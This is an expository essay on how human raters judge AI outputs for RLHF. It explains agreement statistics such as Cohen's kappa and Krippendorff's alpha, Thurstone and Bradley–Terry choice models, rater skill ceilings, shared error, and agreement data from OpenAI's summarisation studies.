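# Human rater agreement and label noise on the best AI outputs

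## What raters are asked to do and how their agreement is measured

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs. A rater (some sources say labeller, annotator or contractor) reads a prompt and one or more outputs, then records a verdict, such as which output is better or how many points out of five an output deserves. Developers use these verdicts to test models and to train them to produce more of what raters liked, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both uses assume that raters can tell better outputs from worse ones. That assumption is safe when an output is full of plain mistakes, but less safe when it is as good as anything the rater could produce or check. The usual evidence on whether the assumption still holds for outputs that good is how often raters agree, so it is important to know what agreement measures.

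### From verdicts to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described an early version of the procedure in detail in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their models wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the team gathered several summaries, some from models at different stages of training and one by the person who wrote the post, and showed raters two at a time. In each pairwise comparison, the rater marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In a separate exercise, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality and for specific traits such as coverage and coherence.

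The team then trained a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns one number as a score. Only differences between scores matter. In the usual formulation, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also gives, the probability that a rater prefers output *a* to output *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)),

where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded verdicts come out as probable as possible. The network has no other access to quality, so a mistaken verdict pulls on the scores just as a correct one does.

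Last, the developers train the policy, the model that writes the outputs, to get high scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing summaries unlike any in the reward model's training data. Outputs from the improved policy can then go back to the raters for another round. If the training works, the raters' job gets harder each round, at least in that they no longer have bad outputs to rule out.

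Automatic checks now do part of this work where a computer can verify the answer, but human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

### Agreeing with others, with oneself and with the truth

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises three properties from a 1980 book by Klaus Krippendorff: reproducibility (two raters agree with each other), stability (one rater gives the same verdict when shown the same item again) and accuracy (the verdict is correct). Reproducibility is a poor stand-in for accuracy, though people often treat it as one. If every rater prefers the longer of two answers, whatever it contains, they will agree with one another, and with themselves a month later, on every item, but they will share the same error whenever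 the shorter answer is better. Low agreement does rule out high accuracy, because if one answer really is better and two raters disagree, one of them has made a mistake.

Shvets (2026) points out in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that researchers measure stability much less often than reproducibility. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, written by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, with or without access to stored facts about the user. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% (17 of 29 pairs) where they had called it "slightly" better. These percentages are rough because so few people took part, but raters who fail to repeat about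 a third of their own choices are unlikely to match a colleague's choices much more often than their own.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a more extreme case in PRISM, a public collection of human ratings. One person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale. They picked the example from cases they had already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common such swings are. One possible cause is that the rater had to give a number but had no basis in the greeting for choosing one.

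Accuracy is the hardest property to measure because it needs an answer key, which most model outputs lack. Researchers instead measure agreement with someone they trust more than the rater. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, define labeller "accuracy" as how often the labeller chose the same summary as the researchers. *Play Favorites* (2025) used 210 items rated by a more expert team and added deliberately damaged outputs to catch inattentive raters. The damaged outputs have known answers, but their flaws are easier to find than whatever is wrong with a very good output.

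### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, and it depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. Two raters gave exactly the same verdict 44.0% of the time and avoided contradicting each other 90.0% of the time. The difference comes from pairs that one rater called equal and the other did not.

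The count also includes agreement by chance. Two raters who choose between two outputs by tossing coins will agree on about half the items. Human raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), choosing the more persuasive of two arguments, agreed 56.0% of the time, barely above chance.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that takes the luck out. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

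where Po is the observed agreement rate and Pe is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; negative values are possible. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction as the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. To find Pe, one takes the share of items that each rater put in a category, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the products over all categories, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out.

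Take two raters who mark 100 outputs as good or flawed, and who split their disagreements evenly between them:

| Both say good | Both say flawed | They disagree | Agreement rate (Po) | Chance agreement (Pe) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |
| 92 | 2 | 6 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |

In the last row, each rater says "good" 95 times. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), which is how often two people would agree if they each said "good" 95% of the time at random, without reading anything. These raters disagree less often than those in the top row, but their kappa is less than half as high.

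This is the base-rate effect, the change in agreement that comes only from one verdict being much more common than the other. A lopsided mix can raise the agreement rate, if raters fall back on the common verdict when in doubt, and lower kappa, because the agreement expected by chance is already so high that a few disagreements can bring actual agreement down to that level. In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) had people check 60 items from a set of ambiguous questions. Average agreement was 98.9% on each of two criteria, but kappa was 0.851 on one and −0.006, just below chance, on the other. The figures fit three votes per item (the paper mentions five annotators), with one dissenting vote out of 180 on each criterion. The kappas differ because two other items drew a unanimous "no" on the first criterion. Park and colleagues rightly attribute the negative value to prevalence, although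 elsewhere in the paper they report kappas of 0.89 to 0.95 for what look like the same questions.

Kappa is therefore not always better than the raw agreement rate. *Play Favorites* reports the raw rate (all three raters agreed 81% of the time) because chance-corrected measures are unreliable on skewed labels. It makes sense to report both, along with the share of items in each category.

### A case where the two statistics disagree

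*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave six language models the meaning of a Persian idiom and asked for the idiom. Two native speakers labeled every answer as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or an invented idiom. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B invented nearly 70% of its idioms. The annotators agreed on 94.0% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.58. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the six, was right about 60% of the time. The annotators agreed on 91.5% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.84. Many researchers describe kappa values in words using the Landis and Koch scale, reproduced in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018). On that scale, agreement was "moderate" for Qwen and "almost perfect" for GPT-4.1, even though the annotators agreed on a larger share of Qwen's answers.

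The results give little support to Hosseini and colleagues' comment that models which hallucinate more get higher agreement. They reason that native speakers spot a crude fabrication at once, while stronger models produce borderline cases. This is a plausible account of how people read idioms, but GPT-4.1 has the second-highest raw agreement rate of the six models, and DeepSeek-V3, which got fewer than a fifth of its idioms right, has the lowest, at 83.5%. The order reverses under kappa, with GPT-4.1 highest, Qwen lowest, and the others between them roughly in order of strength.

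The figures also don't establish that raters agree better on strong outputs. One of the printed figures for Qwen may be wrong. Its shares of correct, mistaken and invented idioms imply a chance agreement of about 54%, so 94.0% agreement would give a kappa near 0.87, not 0.58. A second task, translating English idioms into Persian ones, gives a cleaner comparison because its values roughly fit the label shares. The annotators agreed on 95.85% of Qwen's answers with a kappa of 0.584, and on 90.16% of GPT-4.1's with a kappa of 0.803. Qwen still has the higher raw agreement and the lower kappa. The base rate is enough to explain this, since 94% of Qwen's translations were labeled "invented", which makes chance agreement high.

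So the remark does not hold when the statistic changes, although the annotators did dispute fewer of Qwen's answers than of GPT-4.1's in both tasks. Those answers may have been easier to judge individually, or an annotator who had just seen twenty inventions in a row may have called a doubtful twenty-first an invention too. Neither statistic can separate the two explanations. Hosseini and colleagues recognise the base-rate effect when they use AI models as judges, but do not apply the same reasoning to their human annotators. One AI judge matched the humans on 73% of Qwen's translations with a kappa of only 0.15, and they explain that both sides had called nearly everything invented.

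Percent agreement and kappa also diverge on less extreme material. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people graded search results for engineering drawings. One pair agreed 76.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.51, and another pair agreed 77.2% of the time with a kappa of 0.36.

### Crowding at the top of a scale

Qwen's answers were concentrated in the worst category, but as outputs improve, they become concentrated in the best one. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants*, Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan (2024) had two models write example sentences for bilingual dictionaries pairing English with French, Indonesian or Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Two native speakers per language answered "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" to questions such as whether a sentence was typical, informative and intelligible. French sentences got "Yes"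 over 95% of the time. Tetun sentences contained more obvious errors, and only 56% were judged informative.

Merx and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Alpha for Tetun ranged from 0.449 to 0.548 on those three questions. For French it was 0.378 for typicality, 0.264 for intelligibility and −0.047 for informativeness. The researchers suggest that alpha was higher for Tetun because plain mistakes leave less to subtle judgement and give the statistic more signal to measure. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the French annotators disagreed more often. "Yes" made up 95% of the French labels, so two annotators could differ on at most about one sentence in ten, which is very probably less often than the Tetun annotators differed.

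When ratings crowd into the top category, they also lose information that no choice of statistic can recover. A rater may see that one good French sentence is better than another but be unable to record it, because both deserve a "Yes". Merx and colleagues recommend finer scales for languages in which the models do well, but ratings can crowd at the top of a finer scale too. On the seven-point scale used by Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from their largest feedback-trained model got full marks 45% of the time, against 23% for human-written ones. Pairwise comparison avoids crowding by making the rater choose. Like a finer scale, it assumes that the rater can see differences the original scale couldn't record. A rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded in the same way as a real preference.

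### What "top of the range" can mean

Whether raters perceive more depends on how good the outputs are compared with the raters, and the phrase "the best AI outputs" is vague about this.

"Best" can mean better than what other systems produce. GPT-4.1 ranked first on the Persian test but failed on two in five idioms, and native speakers could see where it failed without much trouble. Ranking first therefore doesn't show whether people can still judge a system's work.

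"Best" can mean better than what the rater could write. A 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues comes close to this case. Raters preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The comparison is indirect because the human summaries came from the people who wrote the posts, not from the raters. People can often judge what they could not have made. For example, a reader who has the post can see that a summary leaves out the main point, whether or not they could have written a better one.

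"Best" can also mean better than the rater can check. Such an output is above the rater's skill ceiling, the level of quality beyond which that person can no longer tell better from worse. The ceiling depends on the rater as much as on the task. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, created fake idioms, one of which changed the proverb that the moon won't stay behind the clouds by replacing the moon with the sun. They report that only native speakers with strong cultural grounding could tell the subtler fakes from genuine expressions. Two raters without that background might both accept every such fake as genuine, and their agreement rate on those fakes would be 100%.

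## A simple model of why agreement falls as outputs improve

Raters may struggle to compare two good outputs because the outputs are nearly equal, or because one is much better in a way the raters cannot see. In both cases, their choices become close to random and agreement falls, but a wrong choice matters much more in the second. A model of paired choices from the 1920s, with one addition, shows how the two cases differ and which measurements could distinguish them.

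### The quality gap and the rater's noise

People who compare the same two handwriting samples on different days do not always pick the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that the impression a sample makes varies around a typical value. The observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so they sometimes pick the worse one, and more often when the typical values are close.

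In the simplest version, every sample's impression varies by the same amount. Write *d* for the quality gap, the true difference in quality between two outputs, and *s* for the rater's noise, the standard deviation of the impression that one output makes. The chance *p* that the rater picks the better output is then

*p* = Φ(*d* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The √2 is there because both impressions vary. A gap as large as the noise gives 76%, and a gap twice as large gives 92%. Only the ratio matters, so halving the noise helps exactly as much as doubling the gap.

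The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with σ, the logistic curve from the reward-model formula, which has nearly the same shape. It gives *p* = σ(*d*/*b*), where *b* sets the amount of noise and *d*/*b* takes the place of the difference in scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that, for a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness, crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring answer about as often as the logistic curve predicted from its lead in score.

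That result supports the shape of the curve as a description of what people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose correctly. Thurstone built his scale from people's judgements, so it measures perceived excellence, and treating *d* as a difference in true quality is an extra assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that often fail in practice, including that a single number captures quality and that it doesn't matter who the rater is. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone described the ideal case for his law as one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. AI developers usually have a few judgements per pair, often from different people.

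Neither formula includes the overall level of quality, so two terrible outputs are as hard to compare as two superb ones if the quality gap and the rater noise are the same. Agreement therefore falls as outputs improve only if improvement narrows the gap or increases the noise, and it plausibly does both. An early policy sometimes writes nonsense, so a same-policy pair (two outputs sampled from one policy for one prompt) often has an obvious loser. As the policy improves, the nonsense disappears and the gaps narrow. Noise may also grow, because a long, intricate answer gives the rater more chances to miss something.

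In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that the gap strongly influences agreement, and give two examples from the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. One pair summarised a post about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new. Both summaries asked that question, and 22 raters split 11 to 11. In another pair, one summary said that the writer was dating a married man who was separated but still lived with his wife, and that friends did not support it. The other left out the separation and was hard to follow. All 22 raters chose the clearer one. Average agreement was also lower on harder pairs, with researchers on that project agreeing about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of pair and 65% on the hardest.

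### A ceiling on what the rater can see

Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models predicted human choices less well when both answers had high scores. They offer three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, the training data contain few such answers, and their scores are close together. The close scores are an example of the narrow gap already described, but the formulas above don't account for a lack of ability.

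The simplest way to add it is to set the rater's skill ceiling at a level *c*. If an output's true quality is *q*, the rater perceives the smaller of *q* and *c*. The gap that enters the formula is then the perceived one,

*d*′ = min(*q*ₐ, *c*) − min(*q*ᵦ, *c*).

Take a rater with a ceiling of 6 and noise of 1, on an arbitrary scale:

| Quality of the better output | Quality of the worse output | True gap | Perceived gap | Chance of picking the better one |
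|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

Without the ceiling, the rater would have a 98% chance of being right when the gap is 3. With the ceiling, the rater does no better on the last pair than on the pair above it, although the true gap is three times as large. A developer can usually get clearer labels by choosing outputs that are further apart in quality, but this doesn't work when both outputs are above the ceiling.

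A sharp cut-off is too simple. A reader may judge the prose of a mathematical proof well but be unable to judge its logic, so the ceiling can differ for each kind of flaw. The limit may also be gradual. Thurstone's full law gives each sample its own amount of noise, and if noise rises steadily with quality, verdicts approach chance without reaching it. A wider quality gap between two samples still makes raters more likely to agree, but the effect shrinks as quality rises.

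### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters each have a chance *p* of picking the better output, and one rater's mistake on a pair makes the other's no more likely. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². So

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Turned round, an agreement rate *A* implies *p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 60% implies about 72%. Putting this together with Thurstone's formula gives the expected agreement for any quality gap:

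| Quality gap, as a multiple of the rater's noise | Chance of picking the better output | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |

Agreement falls towards chance faster than accuracy does. Raters who agree on 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, may each be right on 64%. Their judgments are still useful if there are enough raters.

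Even when mistakes are independent, the inference depends on the two raters being equally accurate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula. For two attentive raters with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it gives an agreement rate of ½ + 2(*p*₁ − ½)(*p*₂ − ½). Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the formula implies that the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time. If the researchers were right 80% of the time, the crowdworkers' figure rises to about 72%.

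The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious and half are coin tosses, raters agree on 75% of pairs and each rater is right on 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so applying the formula to overall agreement probably overestimates accuracy.

### When raters make the same mistake

A worse problem is that the formula gives the same agreement, 73%, for raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are *wrong* 84% of the time. Raters might be wrong that often on pairs where the worse output has an attractive feature, such as a confident tone, though probably not in general. Suppose they are right 84% of the time on ordinary pairs and 16% of the time on misleading ones. Agreement is 73% on both sorts of pair, so it is 73% overall whatever the mix. But accuracy falls from 84% with no misleading pairs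 to 67% when a quarter of pairs are misleading and 50% when half are.

This is shared error. In one possible example, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. They could have caught the mistake by clicking the links.

AI judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared labels from five models and from human readers. Two frontier models from different companies gave the same label on 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60. No model had a kappa above 0.26 with a professional team of annotators. The human readers' kappa with each other was only 0.17, so their labels were not a reliable answer key, and the models may have been right more often than these figures suggest. But the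 models' agreement with each other isn't evidence that they were right, because they may have learned the same tendencies from similar training data.

Majority voting shows the difference between random and shared error most clearly. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the better output, for raters who vote independently:

| Each rater's chance of being right on the pair | 1 rater | 3 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters |
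|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (random error) | 72% | 81% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% (both outputs above the ceiling) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% (shared error) | 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |

Random mistakes fall on both sides and cancel out across raters. Votes from people who cannot see a difference add no information, and when a misleading feature biases every rater slightly toward the worse output, each extra rater makes the wrong verdict more likely. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) describes the same limit in school essay scoring, where averaging over raters doesn't do enough to remove a bias they share.

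*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with experts. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, and 51 lawyers compared outputs from different levels. A single verdict favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time. When the researchers pooled the verdicts for each task, about 17 for each pair of levels, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect. If the lawyers' errors were independent, a majority of 17 verdicts would be right about 93% of the time, so the model predicts a large gain from pooling.

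However, the better documents were also longer. For 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. They note that this may be legitimate, because good legal work often takes more words to cover difficult cases. But if some of the lawyers simply liked long documents, pooling their votes would have strengthened that preference along with their other preferences.

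### What a narrow gap costs in labels

Where errors are random, a developer can buy accuracy by collecting more verdicts. The price rises steeply as the gap narrows. Suppose raters prefer one of two outputs with probability ½ + δ, and a researcher wants to show that this differs from 50%. With a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real preference 80% of the time (its "power"), the number of comparisons needed is roughly

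*n* ≈ 1.96 / δ².

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900. In Thurstone's model, those preferences correspond to quality gaps of about 0.36 and 0.07 times the rater's noise, so a gap one fifth as wide needs 25 times as many comparisons. Careless raters also increase the number needed. If they guess on half the pairs, a 60% preference shows up as 55% and takes nearly 800 comparisons to detect.

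Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same rule with 90% power, which raises the 1.96 to 2.63. Under this rule, a model that wins 56% of comparisons in a small pilot needs about 731 judgements, more than the 500 or so he treats as a typical budget. Lee also found that on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 clear verdicts were within ten percentage points of an even split. He concludes that tests finding no difference are often too small to detect one. His estimates are a best case because he leaves out ties and assumes that judgements are independent.

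*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, likewise warns that pairs that are too similar can yield noisy and expensive labels. Collecting more labels helps only if raters perceive some difference between the outputs. Above the ceiling, δ is zero, so no number of comparisons is enough. If raters share an error, a large sample will give high confidence in the wrong preference. In training, random flips mainly shrink the differences between learned scores, while shared errors can reverse them.

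### Five explanations for bad labels near the top

If labels get worse as outputs improve, the cause could be small gaps between outputs, a skill ceiling, raters who apply different criteria, low effort or shared error. Measures such as kappa and alpha can't distinguish these causes. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) notes that they don't show whether low agreement comes from mistakes, real differences of opinion or unclear instructions.

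Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a stronger version of this. When raters split evenly on a pair, every rater may be wavering between the two outputs, half may firmly prefer one output and half the other, or all may have no preference and have chosen only because the form required it. One-off forced choices from anonymous raters look exactly the same in all three cases, no matter how many are collected.

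Asking raters the same question again can distinguish wavering from firm differences of opinion. Raters who waver will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while raters with firm opinions will repeat them. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting raters' disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other gives exactly the part that comes from lasting differences between people. Adding a "no preference" option then separates raters who waver from those who have no view. They tested this only on simulated data, and repeated questions work less well if raters remember their earlier answers. The method also cannot detect errors that all raters share, because those errors create no differences between them.

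Low effort is harder to identify. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who chooses at random on some share of pairs and judges the rest properly. They propose detecting such raters by showing them some pairs twice, assuming that a careful rater will nearly always repeat a choice. In Thurstone's model, however, a careful rater will often change their mind when the gap is narrow. The two models therefore explain the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* differently. In Liu and colleagues' model, if careful raters never contradict themselves, people paid attention to only 36% of the pairs. In Thurstone's, attentive people could have faced pairs on which they had about an 80% chance of making their usual choice. Repeating pairs with an obvious winner would distinguish these explanations, because only a careless rater should change their choice on those pairs.

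*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among raters who agreed, which is consistent with low effort causing some disagreement. But going back and forth between the two answers was more common among raters who disagreed, which looks more like careful raters struggling to choose between close answers.

Thurstone already worried that people might judge by different criteria. He thought it safe to apply his law to a group only if prejudices for or against particular features did not split it. A rater who values brevity and one who values completeness may both be careful and consistent, yet disagree on most pairs where the longer answer is also more complete.

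Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The table covers five tests. In one of them, raters are helped by critiques, which are written lists of an output's flaws.

| Explanation | Same rater, asked again | Expert raters | Discussion | Critiques | Pairs chosen to be far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | Inconsistent, about as often as two raters disagree | Somewhat better, but they struggle too | Little gain in accuracy | Little gain, as there is little to find | Agreement and accuracy rise towards 100% |
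| Skill ceiling | Inconsistent, unless the rater falls back on a habit such as picking the longer output | Clearly more accurate on the same pairs | Helps only if someone present can see the difference | Large gain, if the rater can check the points raised | No gain while both outputs are above the ceiling |
| Different criteria | Consistent, even where raters disagree with each other | Experts disagree among themselves too | Raters agree once they settle on one criterion | Little gain, unless the critique steers everyone to one criterion | Gain only where one output wins on most criteria |
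| Low effort | Inconsistent even on easy pairs | No better than careful non-experts | Large gain, because people look again | Gain mostly on flaws that raters could have found alone | Agreement rises but stops well short of 100% |
| Shared error | Consistent, and raters agree with each other | Experts reject the majority view, if they don't share the error | No gain, because nobody raises the problem | Accuracy rises, though agreement may fall at first | Agreement is high, but accuracy stays low if the misleading feature still outweighs the gap |

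A rater who guesses on 30% of pairs and gets the rest right is right 85% of the time, so two such raters agree on only about 75% of pairs, even when the better output is obvious. Raters can also agree because they share an error. If each is right on only 10% of misleading pairs, they agree on 82% of them. A critique that raises their accuracy to 50% lowers their agreement to 50%, so a study that measured only agreement would make a useful critique look harmful.

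Agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence about why raters first disagreed, because people who talk until they agree will end up agreeing whatever the cause of the dispute. A better test is whether their verdict matches a known answer, or the verdict of a second group that discussed the pair separately. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed their own labels and explanations, and then each other's. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-review and to 0.69 after the peer review. People evidently recognised some of their own mistakes on a second look, as the low-effort account would predict. But discarding the labels that reviewers reject tends to raise agreement whether or not the reviewers are right.

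*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that noise in the human labels was not the main reason an AI judge often differed from human graders. If it were, the judge's scores should fall both above and below the human scores, and differ from them most often where the humans had disagreed with each other. But on a set of essays by English learners, 99.5% of the judge's errors were scores that were too low. On a test of factual accuracy in long answers, the judge matched the humans on 46.3% of the items they had disagreed about and only 17.4% of the items where they were unanimous, although there were just 23 unanimous items.

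Small quality gaps between outputs and a ceiling on rater skill are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both make a rater inconsistent. Testing pairs with a wider gap should distinguish them, but the researcher needs evidence of the wider gap that doesn't come from the same raters. Choosing pairs on which those raters agree would select outputs below their ceiling, so the ceiling would never show up in the results.

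## Repeated ratings of summaries

Some of the longest-running data on rater agreement are for summaries, which are relatively easy to rate. The source is often short enough to read in a minute or two, so a careful person can check every claim in the summary against it. The fullest early data come from OpenAI, where two overlapping teams collected ratings of Reddit summaries in 2019 and 2020 and got very different levels of agreement.

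### Teaching raters what to agree on

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to pick the best of four summaries of a post. Two contractors agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a contractor agreed only 38% of the time. The contractors may have agreed more with each other than with the researchers who wrote their instructions, although the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in a figure).

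The Reddit results were better evidence that the contractors had a standard of their own. A majority of three contractors preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one on 96% of posts. That model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors looked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. This was a reasonable shortcut, since 26 of the 30 copied summaries that the researchers checked themselves were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that paraphrased. But copying was not what the researchers had meant by a good summary, and they could not have detected the mismatch from the contractors' agreement with each other.

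For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into selecting and training raters. New raters practised on shared comparisons, and for some of these they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss.

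On pairs written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raters then matched researchers 77% of the time and researchers matched each other 73% of the time, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. Chance agreement was 25% with the four summaries used in 2019 and 50% with two, so the fair comparison is kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa barely changed between researchers, from 0.48 to 0.46, but rose from 0.17 to 0.54 between researchers and raters. The two studies used different models, but the size of the change suggests that training and selection brought the raters much closer to the researchers' standard. Training and selection would also have passed on any mistakes in that standard.

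Researchers agreed 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two samples from the same feedback-trained policy, drawn at a high temperature (a setting that makes a model's outputs more varied). They agreed 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a human-written summary with a high-temperature sample from a supervised model trained only to imitate human summaries. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, but such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

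Pooling verdicts also brought raters closer to the researchers. In the data used to train the reward model, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77% of the time. Raters also matched each other 72% of the time. These numbers are close to what independent errors would produce. If every rater and researcher were right on 83% of pairs, any two people would agree on 72%, the majority of three raters would be right on 92%, and that majority would match a researcher on 78%. If half the pairs had been obvious and everyone had guessed on the rest, the majority would have matched the researchers no more often than a single rater did. Measured against the researchers' standard, a good part of the raters' error was therefore probably random.

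### Pairs from the same policy

Mixing policies in one data set makes it hard to see how agreement changes as the average quality of a policy's outputs improves. In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues report agreement separately for pairs of summaries from the same policy, using four sources. Three are sets of Reddit summaries sampled at the same temperature, and the fourth is a set of news summaries sampled at a lower temperature. The table gives agreement in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

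| Who or what is compared | Reddit, 1.3B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B feedback-trained | News, 6.7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 68.6 (1.7) | 70.8 (2.6) | 60.4 (5.9) | 66.9 (4.3) |
| A rater and a majority of other raters | 74.4 (2.0) | 73.1 (2.9) | 66.0 (7.6) | 74.5 (6.8) |
| A rater and the 6.7B reward model | 70.8 (1.8) | 69.7 (1.1) | 62.3 (2.1) | 66.5 (1.3) |
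| A rater and the 1.3B reward model | 65.8 (2.0) | 67.5 (1.1) | 57.4 (2.0) | 64.8 (1.4) |
| The two reward models | 78.8 (1.8) | 78.8 (1.0) | 71.4 (2.0) | 76.6 (1.2) |
| A rater and "pick the longer one" | 54.4 (1.3) | 56.9 (0.6) | 55.8 (2.2) | 62.4 (1.4) |
| A rater and "pick the one that copies more" | 58.0 (1.2) | 56.4 (0.6) | 52.7 (2.1) | 49.6 (1.4) |
| A rater and ROUGE (word overlap with the human summary) | 57.7 (1.3) | 56.9 (0.6) | 49.9 (2.1) | 55.2 (1.4) |
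| A rater and "pick the one the 6.7B supervised model finds likelier" | 61.9 (2.1) | 54.3 (1.2) | 47.3 (2.2) | 47.6 (1.4) |

Agreement between raters falls by 10.4 points between the two larger Reddit models. The standard error of that difference is √(2.6² + 5.9²), or about 6.4 points, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the feedback-trained model, whose standard error of 5.9 points is what about 70 independent pairs would give. A study would need about 320 pairs from each model, with each pair judged by two raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size.

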